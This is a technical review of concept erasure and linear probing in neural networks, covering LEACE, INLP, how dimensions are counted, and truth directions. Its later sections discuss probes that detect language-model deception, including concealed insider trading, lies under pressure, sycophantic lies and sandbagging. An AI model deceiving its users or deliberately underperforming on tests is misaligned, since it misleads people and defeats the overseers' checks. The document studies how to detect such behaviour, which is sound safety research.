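Linear guardedness limits how far a linear probe can lower its expected loss, but the probe can still be accurate. Suppose that nine "yes" inputs have a score of 1 and a tenth has a score of −9, while nine "no" inputs have a score of −1 and a tenth has a score of 9. Both averages are 0, so the label is linearly guarded, yet answering "yes" whenever the score is positive is right 90% of the time. A logistic regression would not find this rule, because the two outliers would add too much to its loss. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that such outliers can distort mean projection and propose replacing the averages with a multidimensional median, but this takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

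Guardedness also doesn't prevent a nonlinear reader from recovering the concept. Let A and S be independent coin flips with values of 1 and −1, and let the activation be (A, AS). Neither coordinate is correlated with S, so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying the coordinates gives A²S, which equals S. Nonlinear readers differ in what they can recover. After INLP, the small neural network could still recover gender from the word vectors, but a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel did no better than chance.

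Removing nonlinear information is much harder. Shao and colleagues extended SAL with kernels, which apply a linear method to nonlinear functions of the data. Belrose and colleagues point out that erasure fitted with one kernel tends not to protect against others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the task "largely an open problem". Two later methods aim at it directly:

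- Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information disappears along the way. The cost was lower for activations from more capable models, which keep different features better separated.
- *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a network to produce a code that is independent of the concept but still allows the original activation to be reconstructed once the concept's value is added. If both conditions hold, no reader of any kind can recover the concept from the code.

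Such a guarantee depends on making the edited data independent of the concept in practice. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the two, and notes that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

Even after a concept is guarded across a whole dataset, a linear probe may still recover it within one part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender could be guarded across a set of biographies but still be readable among the nurses alone. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a concept is correlated with a two-class task label, no edit can guard the concept both overall and within each task class while keeping any difference between the classes' average activations.

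Their medical example shows why. A hospital wants to share activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Of the patients with a tube, 88% had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a score is on average 1 higher for patients with a collapsed lung, with or without a tube. The tube group would then average 0.77 higher than the other group simply because more of its patients have a collapsed lung. To make the two averages equal, the edit has to lower the scores of tube patients by 0.77 relative to other patients with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use that gap to detect the tube.

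The effect appeared in the real X-rays. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the activations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so a standard audit would have found no leak. But tubes were still detectable within each diagnosis. He et al. propose a variant of LEACE that removes the covariance with the concept separately within each task class. It restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost on collapsed lungs after LEACE, and it leaked about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE did. The variant leaves the overall correlation between tubes and the activations in place, but someone who knew the diagnosis could already have guessed that correlation.

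*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) checks for both kinds of leak by training separate linear probes within each task class and a nonlinear probe on all the data. It concludes that its edits preserve the task better than other edits with the same linear leakage, but don't remove the concept completely.

LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the inputs used to compute the edit. A logistic regression fitted to those inputs after the edit performs at chance by construction, so its failure is no evidence that the concept is gone. On new inputs, the class averages still differ. He and colleagues show that, after whitening, the squared length of this difference grows in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of inputs used to compute the edit.

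## Why the number of removed directions does not measure a concept

After a researcher has removed k probe directions, a new probe can often still predict the label, but this does not show that the concept occupies more than k dimensions. With the activations (S+N, N), for example, INLP takes two rounds to remove S, although S is a single quantity and one well-chosen projection removes it. Jin and colleagues prove that this kind of miscount occurs even with unlimited data, and they measure it in simulations and in a real video model.

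### Two published counts

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP to hide a concept from linear probes, not to measure its dimension. But when they explained why removing a few hand-picked directions fails, they wrote that the gender subspace of word vectors is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Haghighatkhah and colleagues later repeated the experiment and reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance with a single projection.

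More recently, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) asked in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* whether video models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 represent physical quantities in a few reusable variables, as a physics engine does, or spread them over many dimensions. They used a procedure like INLP and stopped when a new probe performed near chance. Telling possible videos from impossible ones, in which objects vanish or change shape, took about 20 "independent features". A ball's direction of motion took 40–50, and up to 80 near the model's output. They concluded that the representation is distributed, based on these counts and other evidence, such as neurons whose preferred directions of motion cover the full circle.

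The number of removed directions varies with the details of the procedure. In one description, the method stops when the direction probe explains less than 30% of the variance in held-out videos, and in another it stops at 10%. For layer 8 of one model, a table lists 136 dimensions for the concept of direction. In a separate experiment on the same layer, with 240 training videos, the sequence reached the 10% cutoff after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions, since each direction probe has two outputs.

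### Five meanings of dimension

Jin and colleagues distinguish five quantities that people might mean by a concept's dimension. The table gives their values for two labels. The first is whether S is positive when the activation is (S+N, N). The second is whether two independent coordinates have the same sign. S, N and the two independent coordinates are normally distributed with mean 0.

| Quantity | Meaning | Is S positive? | Do the signs agree? |
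|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of underlying variables that determine the label | 1 | 2 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest scores that contain everything the activation reveals about the label | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of the covariance with the label | Number of independent directions that covary with the label | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum guarding rank | Smallest rank of a linear edit that makes the label unreadable | 1 | 1 |
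| Erasure count | Number of removals before a new linear probe fails | 2 | 0 |

An erasure count can be too low as well as too high. In the second example, neither coordinate is correlated with the label, so a linear probe fails before anything is removed and the erasure count is 0. But a nonlinear probe can recover the label from both coordinates together, and deleting either coordinate prevents this. The guarding rank is therefore 0 if only linear probes must be stopped, and 1 if all probes must be.

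When a probe predicts several outputs, one round can remove several directions. In that case, Jin and colleagues report the number of rounds separately from the rank of the total edit.

### One concept, one removal or two

Their first theorem concerns the activations (S+aN, N), where a is any fixed number. The running example is the case a = 1. The label is again whether S is positive, so its covariances with the two coordinates are proportional to (1, 0). With a least-squares probe, the proof takes three steps:

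1. The covariance matrix has rows (1+a², a) and (a, 1), so the probe is proportional to (1, −a). Its score is (S+aN) − aN = S.
2. Projecting out (1, −a) leaves only the part of the activation along (a, 1). The score along that direction is a(S+aN) + N = aS + (1+a²)N.
3. If a = 0, this score is N, which says nothing about the label, so the count is 1. If a is any other number, the score contains some S and a new probe can use it. Removing the second direction leaves nothing, so the count is 2.

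Yet one direction is enough for every value of a. The score along (1, −a) equals S, so the sufficient linear dimension is 1. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, N), which is independent of the label, so the minimum guarding rank is also 1.

Regularisation doesn't correct the count. With a penalty of λ on the squared weights, the probe points along (1+λ, −a). A larger penalty brings it closer to the mean-difference direction, (1, 0), but it doesn't reach that direction for any finite λ, so the count is still 2.

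However, the second probe may be weak. After the first removal, a linear probe can predict a share a²/(a² + (1+a²)²) of the variance of S. This share is about 1% when a = 0.1 and peaks at 20% when a = 1. A researcher who stops when accuracy falls below some threshold could therefore count only one direction when a is small.

Going from (S, N) to (S+aN, N) is a shear, a change of coordinates that slants one axis and loses no information. Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that networks can undergo such changes without changing their output. If the next layer multiplies an activation by a weight matrix W, multiplying the activation by any invertible matrix D and replacing W with WD⁻¹ gives the same result. Cain did this to a small network that classified handwritten digits. Its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity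 between two activations changed by 0.13 on average, and each input kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. Jin and colleagues add that a whole-number count can change too, while the sufficient dimension and guarding rank stay fixed.

The theorem also bears on the idea that networks store concepts redundantly. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) estimated a gender subspace in the language model BERT with logistic regression and with LEACE. A probe could read gender just as well from either subspace as from the full activations. But after they removed the logistic regression subspace, a probe could still read gender from the rest. They suggest that the activations contain redundant information about gender. This may be right, but (S+N, N) shows the same pattern without a second copy of S.

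### Several outputs

The direction probes in the video study predict two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle of motion, and each round removes both of the probe's directions. The second theorem covers this kind of procedure. Let S and N each consist of r independent numbers, and let the probe predict all of S. The activation (S+aN, N) then has 2r coordinates.

Without a shear, the first round removes r dimensions and leaves N. With any shear, what remains after the first round still covaries with all r parts of S, so the second round removes another r dimensions and leaves nothing. The total rises from r to 2r, or from two to four for a two-output probe, although r dimensions are enough both to predict S and to erase it.

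Since 2r is also the number of coordinates, the procedure has measured the size of the space. Jin and colleagues got a more extreme result in a simulation with eight coordinates and a two-part label, where they applied random linear maps to the data and then removed one direction at a time. The number of removed directions was 2 when the maps were rotations, but it was 8 in all 200 trials when the maps stretched some directions at least three times as much as others.

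### A simulated angle

In practice, researchers use limited data, approximate training and a stopping threshold. To test whether the miscount still occurs under these conditions, Jin and colleagues applied the video study's published settings to a simulated angle. S was the sine and cosine of a random angle, N was a pair of independent normal variables with the same variances, and the four-coordinate activation was (S+aN, N). The sequence stopped when a probe explained less than 10% of the variance of held-out data or its average angular error exceeded 80 degrees.

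With 4,000 samples, all 20 runs without a shear stopped after one removal. So did all 20 with a weak shear of a = 0.25. With shears of 0.5 or more, every run went on to at least a second removal. Smaller samples blurred the difference:

| Samples | Runs that continued after one removal, a = 0 | Runs that continued after one removal, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
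| 4,000 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With 500 samples of four coordinates each, a second probe often passed the threshold even without shear. The video study's velocity data set contains 392 videos, with 1,024 coordinates per activation.

At a = 1 with 4,000 samples, the average number of removed directions was 5.75, even though Jin and colleagues stopped the runs after eight removals. Joseph and colleagues double the number of direction probes to get a dimension, which would give 11.5 dimensions in a four-dimensional space. This can happen because the procedure doesn't orthogonalise new probes against earlier ones, so a removed direction can come back, as in Mackey's example. The data in these runs still varied in about two dimensions after the last removal.

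### Stretching the features of a video model

Jin and colleagues also tested frozen features from V-JEPA 2, using labels for whether a hand in a photograph was touching something. They applied linear maps that stretched some directions more than others, removed ten probe directions in the new coordinates, and mapped the features back. They then trained a probe on these features in the original coordinates, so any difference came from the removal and not from the final probe. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

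| Largest stretch ÷ smallest stretch | AUROC after ten removals |
|---|---|
| 1 (no stretching) | .599 |
| 2 | .666 |
| 3 | .673 |
| 5 | .745 |
| 10 | .791 |

Before Jin and colleagues removed any directions, the predictions were the same in all these coordinate systems. The differences appeared even though the team rescaled every coordinate to variance 1 after the stretch, a common preprocessing step. When they instead rotated the features in 20 different ways, the results didn't change, because rotations preserve right angles.

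In a stricter version, Jin and colleagues used separate images to choose the directions, train the final probe and test it. After ten removals, the average AUROC was .665 without stretching and .776 with a tenfold stretch, and it was higher with the stretch in all 25 comparisons. They describe the study as exploratory. The labels are imperfect, since the presence of an object in the photograph almost determines whether the label is "contact". This doesn't weaken the comparison much, because both versions use the same labels in different coordinates.

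### Carrying the metric along

The counts disagree because projection relies on right angles, and stretches and shears change which directions are at right angles. A metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. One can define a metric with any symmetric matrix G for which wᵀGw is positive for every non-zero w. Two weight vectors u and w then count as orthogonal if uᵀGw = 0, and removing w replaces an activation x with

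x − (w·x) · Gw/(wᵀGw).

If G is the identity matrix, this is projection deflation. If G is the covariance matrix C, this is score deflation, because the vector Cw/(wᵀCw) is the loading.

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of removed directions is the same in all coordinate systems if the researcher transforms the metric along with the activations. If a matrix A turns each activation, written as a row, from x into xA, the metric must change from G to AᵀGA. The probe and its penalty must also change to match. For example, multiplying a coordinate by 10 divides its required weight by 10 and its squared-weight penalty by 100. A researcher who applies the usual penalty in both coordinate systems therefore fits two different probes.

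The running example has two natural choices of metric. One makes the axes of (S, N) perpendicular, and the other makes the axes of (S+N, N) perpendicular. The table shows what remains after removing one least-squares probe direction, and the final number of directions removed.

| Metric | In the coordinates (S, N) | In the coordinates (S+N, N) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right angles for (S, N) | (0, N), count 1 | (N, N), count 1 |
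| Ordinary right angles for (S+N, N) | (0, N+S/2), count 2 | (S/2+N, S/2+N), count 2 |

The two entries in each row describe the same edit in different coordinates, and their counts agree. The counts differ between rows. Transforming the metric makes the result consistent across coordinates, but it does not determine which metric to start from.

### Is there a right metric?

The covariance matrix is a convenient metric because recomputing it on the new activations gives AᵀCA, which is the correct transformation. In the V-JEPA 2 test, removing ten directions in the covariance metric gave an AUROC of .518 however much Jin and colleagues stretched the features. This invariance holds only for the plain sample covariance. Many researchers use shrinkage estimators, which stabilise the covariance matrix by mixing it with a multiple of the identity, and the result then depends on the coordinates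 again.

Covariance depends on the inputs the researcher collected as well as on the network, so it is still not the correct metric in any deeper sense. If N is correlated with S in one set of prompts and independent of it in another, different directions count as orthogonal in the two sets, even though the model is the same. The resulting count also reveals little about how the network computes a concept. For a single label, score deflation with the least-squares probe is the same as LEACE, so the count is 1 for every concept that a linear probe can detect at all.

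Other proposals base the metric on how a language model uses its activations. To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises the "causal inner product" that Kiho Park and others proposed for these vectors. This inner product makes two concepts orthogonal if they are causally separable, meaning that one can vary freely without the other, like a word's language and its gender. In practice, researchers compute it for vectors u and v as uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

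This inner product also transforms correctly when the coordinates change, since the unembedding vectors must change inversely to preserve the model's predictions. An erasure count that used it would therefore be the same in any coordinate system, but it could differ from the count in the covariance metric of the activations. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the unembedding vectors don't depend on the input, and proposes an "atomic inner product" on the activations themselves. This product is defined to make the basic units of the representation orthogonal, so constructing it requires knowing those units first.

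Park now argues that no single inner product is enough. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), Park, Nief and colleagues measure the distance between two activations by how much the model's predictions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. Near any one activation, this amounts to using the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current next-token probabilities, as the inner product. Whether two directions are at right angles therefore depends on the prompt. A steering method that uses this geometry changed a target concept in the language model Gemma-3-4B with less disturbance to other predictions than adding the probe's weights to the activation, which is some evidence that the geometry is useful. But the theory was not designed for counting dimensions, and it applies directly only to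 activations that feed into next-token probabilities or a similar output, while researchers often probe middle layers.

### What small samples leave behind

A concept can remain readable even after the right kind of edit because the researcher estimated its direction from too few examples. Jin and colleagues simulated activations with 1,024 independent normal coordinates and labeled each activation by the sign of its first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate would remove the concept completely. They instead projected out the mean difference between the two classes, estimated from a sample, then trained a new probe on separate data.

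| Samples used to estimate the direction | AUROC of the new probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | .881 |
| 1,000 | .754 |
| 2,000 | .683 |
| 4,000 | .622 |
| 8,000 | .572 |
| True direction | .499 |

The estimated direction can be far from the true one because small errors in many coordinates add up. The true mean difference has a length of about 1.6. With 100 samples, the estimate has a typical error of 0.2 in each of the other 1,023 coordinates, for a combined length of about 6.4. The estimated direction is therefore around 76 degrees away from the true one, and projecting it out barely affects the concept. With 8,000 samples, the angle is still about 24 degrees.

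In this example, the network stores the concept in exactly one direction. A researcher who estimated that direction from 100 samples, removed it, and still found an AUROC of .881 might conclude that the concept is stored in many directions.

Results on real features follow the same trend. Jin and colleagues applied LEACE with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance to V-JEPA 2's features for hand contact. The AUROC of a new probe was .876 when they computed the edit from 100 images and .647 when they used 6,000. Nobody knows the concept's true dimension, so the .647 could reflect estimation error, a concept that takes up several dimensions, or both. Naowarat and colleagues also found that LEACE left information behind in the speech model HuBERT when they used separate data to compute the edit, train the probe and test it. Many earlier studies of erasure computed the edit and trained the probe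 on the same data, which hides the problem.

### Counting in the model's own coordinates

A model's coordinates may be less arbitrary than the theorem suggests. Cain's argument applies when the next operation is a matrix multiplication. In a transformer, the layers read from and add to a shared activation, the residual stream, which they normalise before using. A common form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the activation by a multiple of its length. Rotations leave the length unchanged, so one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights without affecting the output, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Stretches and shears change the length of some activations relative to others, so they would generally change what the model computes.

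RMSNorm can limit the permitted changes further because it also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor. Unless one moves these factors into the neighbouring weights, the only rotations and reflections generally permitted are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). All of these changes preserve right angles, so they do not change the erasure count.

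This is a good reason to regard a count in the residual stream's own coordinates as a reproducible fact about the model, but it doesn't make the count the concept's dimension. If a network used the coordinates (S+N, N) and normalised them, the count would be 2 without anyone changing the coordinates, yet S would still be a single quantity that one projection can remove.

Jin and colleagues accept that a count can describe the result of a declared procedure. They ask researchers to state the metric, the probe's loss function and penalty, the covariance estimator, the sample and the stopping rule. Researchers can use such a count to decide, for example, how many random directions to remove in a control experiment. Comparing counts between layers is riskier, because each layer can mix a concept with other variation differently. The rise from 40–50 features for direction to 80 near the output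 of the video model could come from a change in this mixing, even if the number of variables that represent direction stays the same.

The video study's steering experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the final count. Joseph and colleagues edited the activations of held-out videos to point toward one target direction of motion, then read the result with a probe trained on different videos from those used to find the steering directions. Before the edit, the reading was 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left an error above 50 degrees, while using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9. Changing this reading therefore took many of the estimated directions in V-JEPA 2's own coordinates. Estimation error may partly explain this, since 240 training videos can't determine a direction in 1,024 dimensions very precisely.

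## Separating truth, style and deception when their directions overlap

A truth probe for a language model should respond to whether a statement is true, not to its style or to an instruction to lie. These concepts often occur together in the training examples, so their estimated directions overlap, and removing one direction can damage another. Part of the overlap comes from the choice of examples and part from the network, and each part needs a different remedy.

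### Truth and negation

Many studies of truth use statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. Linear probes trained on them do very well on new statements of the same form but can fail when the statements contain "not". *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on the base versions of two language models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any training to answer questions. A probe trained on simple statements ranked negated ones the wrong way round, with true ones scoring about 1.3 standard deviations below false ones in OLMo 2 and 1.4 below in Apertus. The probe's direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. Other probes identified the truth of every statement, so the activations did contain the right information.

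Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that some truth classifiers failed on negated statements. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that language models represent truth along a linear direction that generalizes across topics and sentence structures. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure on negation with two directions. A general truth direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. A polarity direction also separates them, but in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

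Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let A be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product TA is 1 whenever the city and the country belong together, with or without "not". Suppose the activation contains

Tg + TAp,

where g is the general truth direction and p is the polarity direction. The difference between true and false statements is then 2(g + p) for affirmative statements and 2(g − p) for negated ones. In a data set with only affirmative statements, T and TA are always equal, so no method can tell g from p.

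Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated, and measured the true–false difference for affirmative and negated statements separately in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine between the two differences was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. If they are equally long, the polarity direction p has about 2.4 times the squared length of the general truth direction g. A direction estimated from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The leading direction of the true–false differences, found without using the polarity labels, had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. An analyst who extracted directions in order of size would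 therefore get polarity first.

The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. The two-dimensional account may therefore describe a stage in the computation when the model has looked up the fact but not finished combining it with the negation.

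### How far truth directions carry over

Failure on negation may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed this and tested it by training probes on six topics in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues report that its probes generalized well when statements were changed in simple logical ways, but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

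Poulis and colleagues found other limits. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Probes for differently worded questions agreed closely, so the request for an evaluation mattered more than its wording. Task difficulty also mattered. One probe was trained on statements about how many cities in a list of two are in a given country. Its AUROC on lists of five was only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Yet a probe trained on one-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on factual statements at layer 25.

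To test how well one direction captures truth, Vicidomini compared the leading direction of the true–false differences with an ordinary linear probe. Their AUROCs were 0.938 and 0.989, respectively, on 45 pairs of well-known facts, and 0.638 and 0.841 on a mixture of two larger data sets. Vicidomini concludes that the dimension of truth grows when the facts are obscure or varied. But the linear probe also uses only one direction, so the gap doesn't show that truth needs more dimensions. The gap could just as well reflect other variation that the probe cancels and the leading direction doesn't. For example, if the activations are (S+N, N), where S is the signal and N is unrelated variation, the probe direction (1, −1) recovers S exactly, while the mean difference (1, 0) gives S+N.

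Truth directions for different kinds of fact seem to be arranged similarly in different models. Vicidomini computed a truth direction for each category of fact in 14 small models from six families, then compared the pattern of angles between these directions across models. The agreement was positive in all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after correction for measurement noise.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and a probe trained on one kind transferred well to the others. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. However, one probe trained on all the data sets together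 did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on a single kind of statement doesn't find it.

The angle between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to transfer. Across pairs of data sets, the ordinary cosine between probe directions accounted for 56% of the variance in AUROC. Ying and colleagues got 98% with a different measure,

vᵀCw / √(vᵀCv · wᵀCw),

where C is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Part of the close fit is to be expected, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right there, so any probe whose scores agree with it must be nearly right too. The measure also requires labels from the test domain, so it can explain a failure but cannot warn of one on a new kind of lie.

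To isolate narrow directions, Ying and colleagues applied INLP in stages. They first removed directions that worked for all domains, then directions that worked for some of them, and then trained probes on each domain separately. Each resulting direction was accurate on its own domain and near chance on the others. This shows that the general directions missed some of what predicts truth, but it doesn't prove that the model has a separate notion of truth for each domain. Projecting out a probe's direction can leave part of the concept behind, mixed with other variation. If that variation differs between domains, the remainder will look specific to one domain even when the domains share the same underlying quantity.

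### What deception probes respond to

A false statement can be an honest mistake, so detecting deception requires more than a truth probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The probes then detected more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs above 0.96. Later tests found that similar probes also react to fiction and role-play.

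In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined which training choices affect a probe's performance. The two examples in each training pair had the same response and differed only in the instruction. The researchers left out the last five tokens of the response, so the probe was trained on "The blue whale is the" without the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. This design held the literal truth of the statement constant. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, statements, layers and token selections. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

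| Instructions used for training | Average AUROC on ten data sets |
|---|---|
| Default honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each data set, chosen from the test results | 0.797 |

On one set of lies told under pressure, the default probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The last row of the table overstates what a user could achieve, because picking the best of many probes on the test data would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance. Probes trained on examples from the same data set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets, so those nine were almost perfectly separable, although the probes may have used cues unrelated to deception.

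In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to remove such cues by keeping only some principal components. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested them on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For each of the 100 largest components, a language model described the examples at both ends and rated how likely the contrast was to carry over. They used these ratings to select 19 components. For comparison, they also ran a search that used labelled examples from the target data set to add components one by one as long as they helped.

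| Components available to the probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 14–15 (on average) chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse than the search with target labels. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most did no better than using the full activation. The probe had relied mainly on features of the role-playing examples, while the components that transferred represented the contrast more abstractly. The study covers one model and one training set. The modest gain on sandbagging shows that descriptions alone recover only part of what transfers.

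Ying and colleagues built a data set that separates literal truth from what the user expects. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they label a true statement as the lie because it goes against the request. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. This is well below the chance level of 0.5, so the probe must have partly learned literal truth, with the labels reversed. They control their pairs of sycophantic and honest answers in a similar way, keeping the question and user biography the same and changing which answer the user prefers.

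Training can also change how these concepts relate. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. So an overlap measured in one version of a model may not hold in another.

### Style and content

Separating style from content is difficult because writers choose both. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether the two can be separated, and notes that topic helps to predict the author in some data sets. A direction that distinguishes two authors could therefore mostly represent the topics they write about.

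*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* assumes that models only partly separate style from content. It finds important content directions from statements written in a neutral style, then projects them out while an add-on to the model learns an author's style. The resulting texts matched the author's style more closely, copied less of the training content and kept more of the content the user had asked for. The method depends on the neutral statements differing in content but not in style. It is similar to the chemists' filter that estimates the effect of temperature in a separate experiment.

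*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) computes a separate vector for each of seven aspects of style (tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features). Each vector is the difference in activations between a text in the author's style and paraphrases that keep the content but reverse one aspect, for example by making figurative language literal. The vectors shared a common part, and after it was removed, the remainders conflicted in pairs. The paper interprets the common part as the author's overall style, but it could also come from the design, since anything that distinguishes the author's text from a machine-written paraphrase would enter all seven vectors.

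Style may not have the same direction throughout activation space. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 regions and found ten main directions of variation within each. Some directions followed meaning, while others followed form, such as letter case and punctuation. Regions centred on a single word tended to vary more in form, and those covering a broad topic more in meaning. Projecting one style direction out of every activation could therefore remove form in one region and meaning in another. Shafran and colleagues did not test this or study truth or deception.

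### Overlap from the examples and overlap in the model

If false statements in the training set also tend to be informal, the mean difference between true and false statements will include formality. Two small examples show how this correlation in the data differs from overlap between directions in the model. Let S be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let N be 1 for formal statements and −1 for informal ones, with equal numbers of each.

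Let S stand for truth and N for formality. In one model, the activation is (S, N), so truth and formality have perpendicular directions. But 80% of the true statements in the sample are formal and 80% of the false ones are informal, which gives S and N a correlation of 0.6. In the other model, the activation is (S+N, N), so the directions are not perpendicular, but the labels are independent.

| | Correlated labels, (S, N) | Overlapping directions, (S+N, N) |
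|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for truth, up to scale | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Mean difference for formality, up to scale | (0.6, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between them | 28° | 45° |
| Angle after balancing the labels | 90° | 45° |

The estimated directions are closer together in the model that represents the concepts separately. A small angle between two mean differences is therefore not evidence that the network represents the concepts together.

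A formula from He and colleagues shows where the extra part comes from. The covariance of the activations with truth is the average covariance within each style plus a second term. This term is proportional to the difference between the average formal and informal activations times the difference between the two styles' shares of true statements. With correlated labels, the vector (1, 0.6) splits into (0.64, 0) from within the styles and (0.36, 0.6) from the association between style and truth. If each style has the same share of true statements, the second term is zero.

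To tell the two kinds of overlap apart, a researcher needs true and false statements in both formal and informal styles. The difference between true and false statements within one style gives a truth direction that is unaffected by any association between truth and style in the examples. Likewise, the difference between styles among true statements gives a style direction. If these directions are still not perpendicular, the overlap is in the model, at least in the coordinates the researcher is using. The researcher should also compare the truth directions from formal and informal statements. They could differ, as those from affirmative and negated statements do, and an average over both styles would hide this.

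Correlated labels affect a probe less than they affect the mean difference, but they can still affect it. In the example with the activation (S, N), the least-squares probe for truth is exactly (1, 0). If each coordinate also contains independent noise with variance 1, formality becomes useful as indirect evidence of truth, and the probe becomes proportional to (1, 0.37).

Small details of the examples, such as punctuation, can also create overlap. Vicidomini's statements end in a full stop, so the last token is the same in the true and false versions. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer, such as "star" or "planet". True and false statements were then slightly separable even before the first layer, with an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models, so the direction partly reflected the words themselves.

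Deflation does not repair directions estimated from correlated labels. Suppose a researcher projects out the formality direction (0.6, 1) and then recomputes the mean difference for truth. The new truth direction lies along (1, −0.6), which gives the score S − 0.6N. This score is uncorrelated with formality in the original sample only because the negative weight on N offsets the association between truth and formality. Among true statements, formal ones score lower than informal ones. In a new sample with balanced labels, the score has a correlation of −0.51 with formality.

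### Removing several properties in turn

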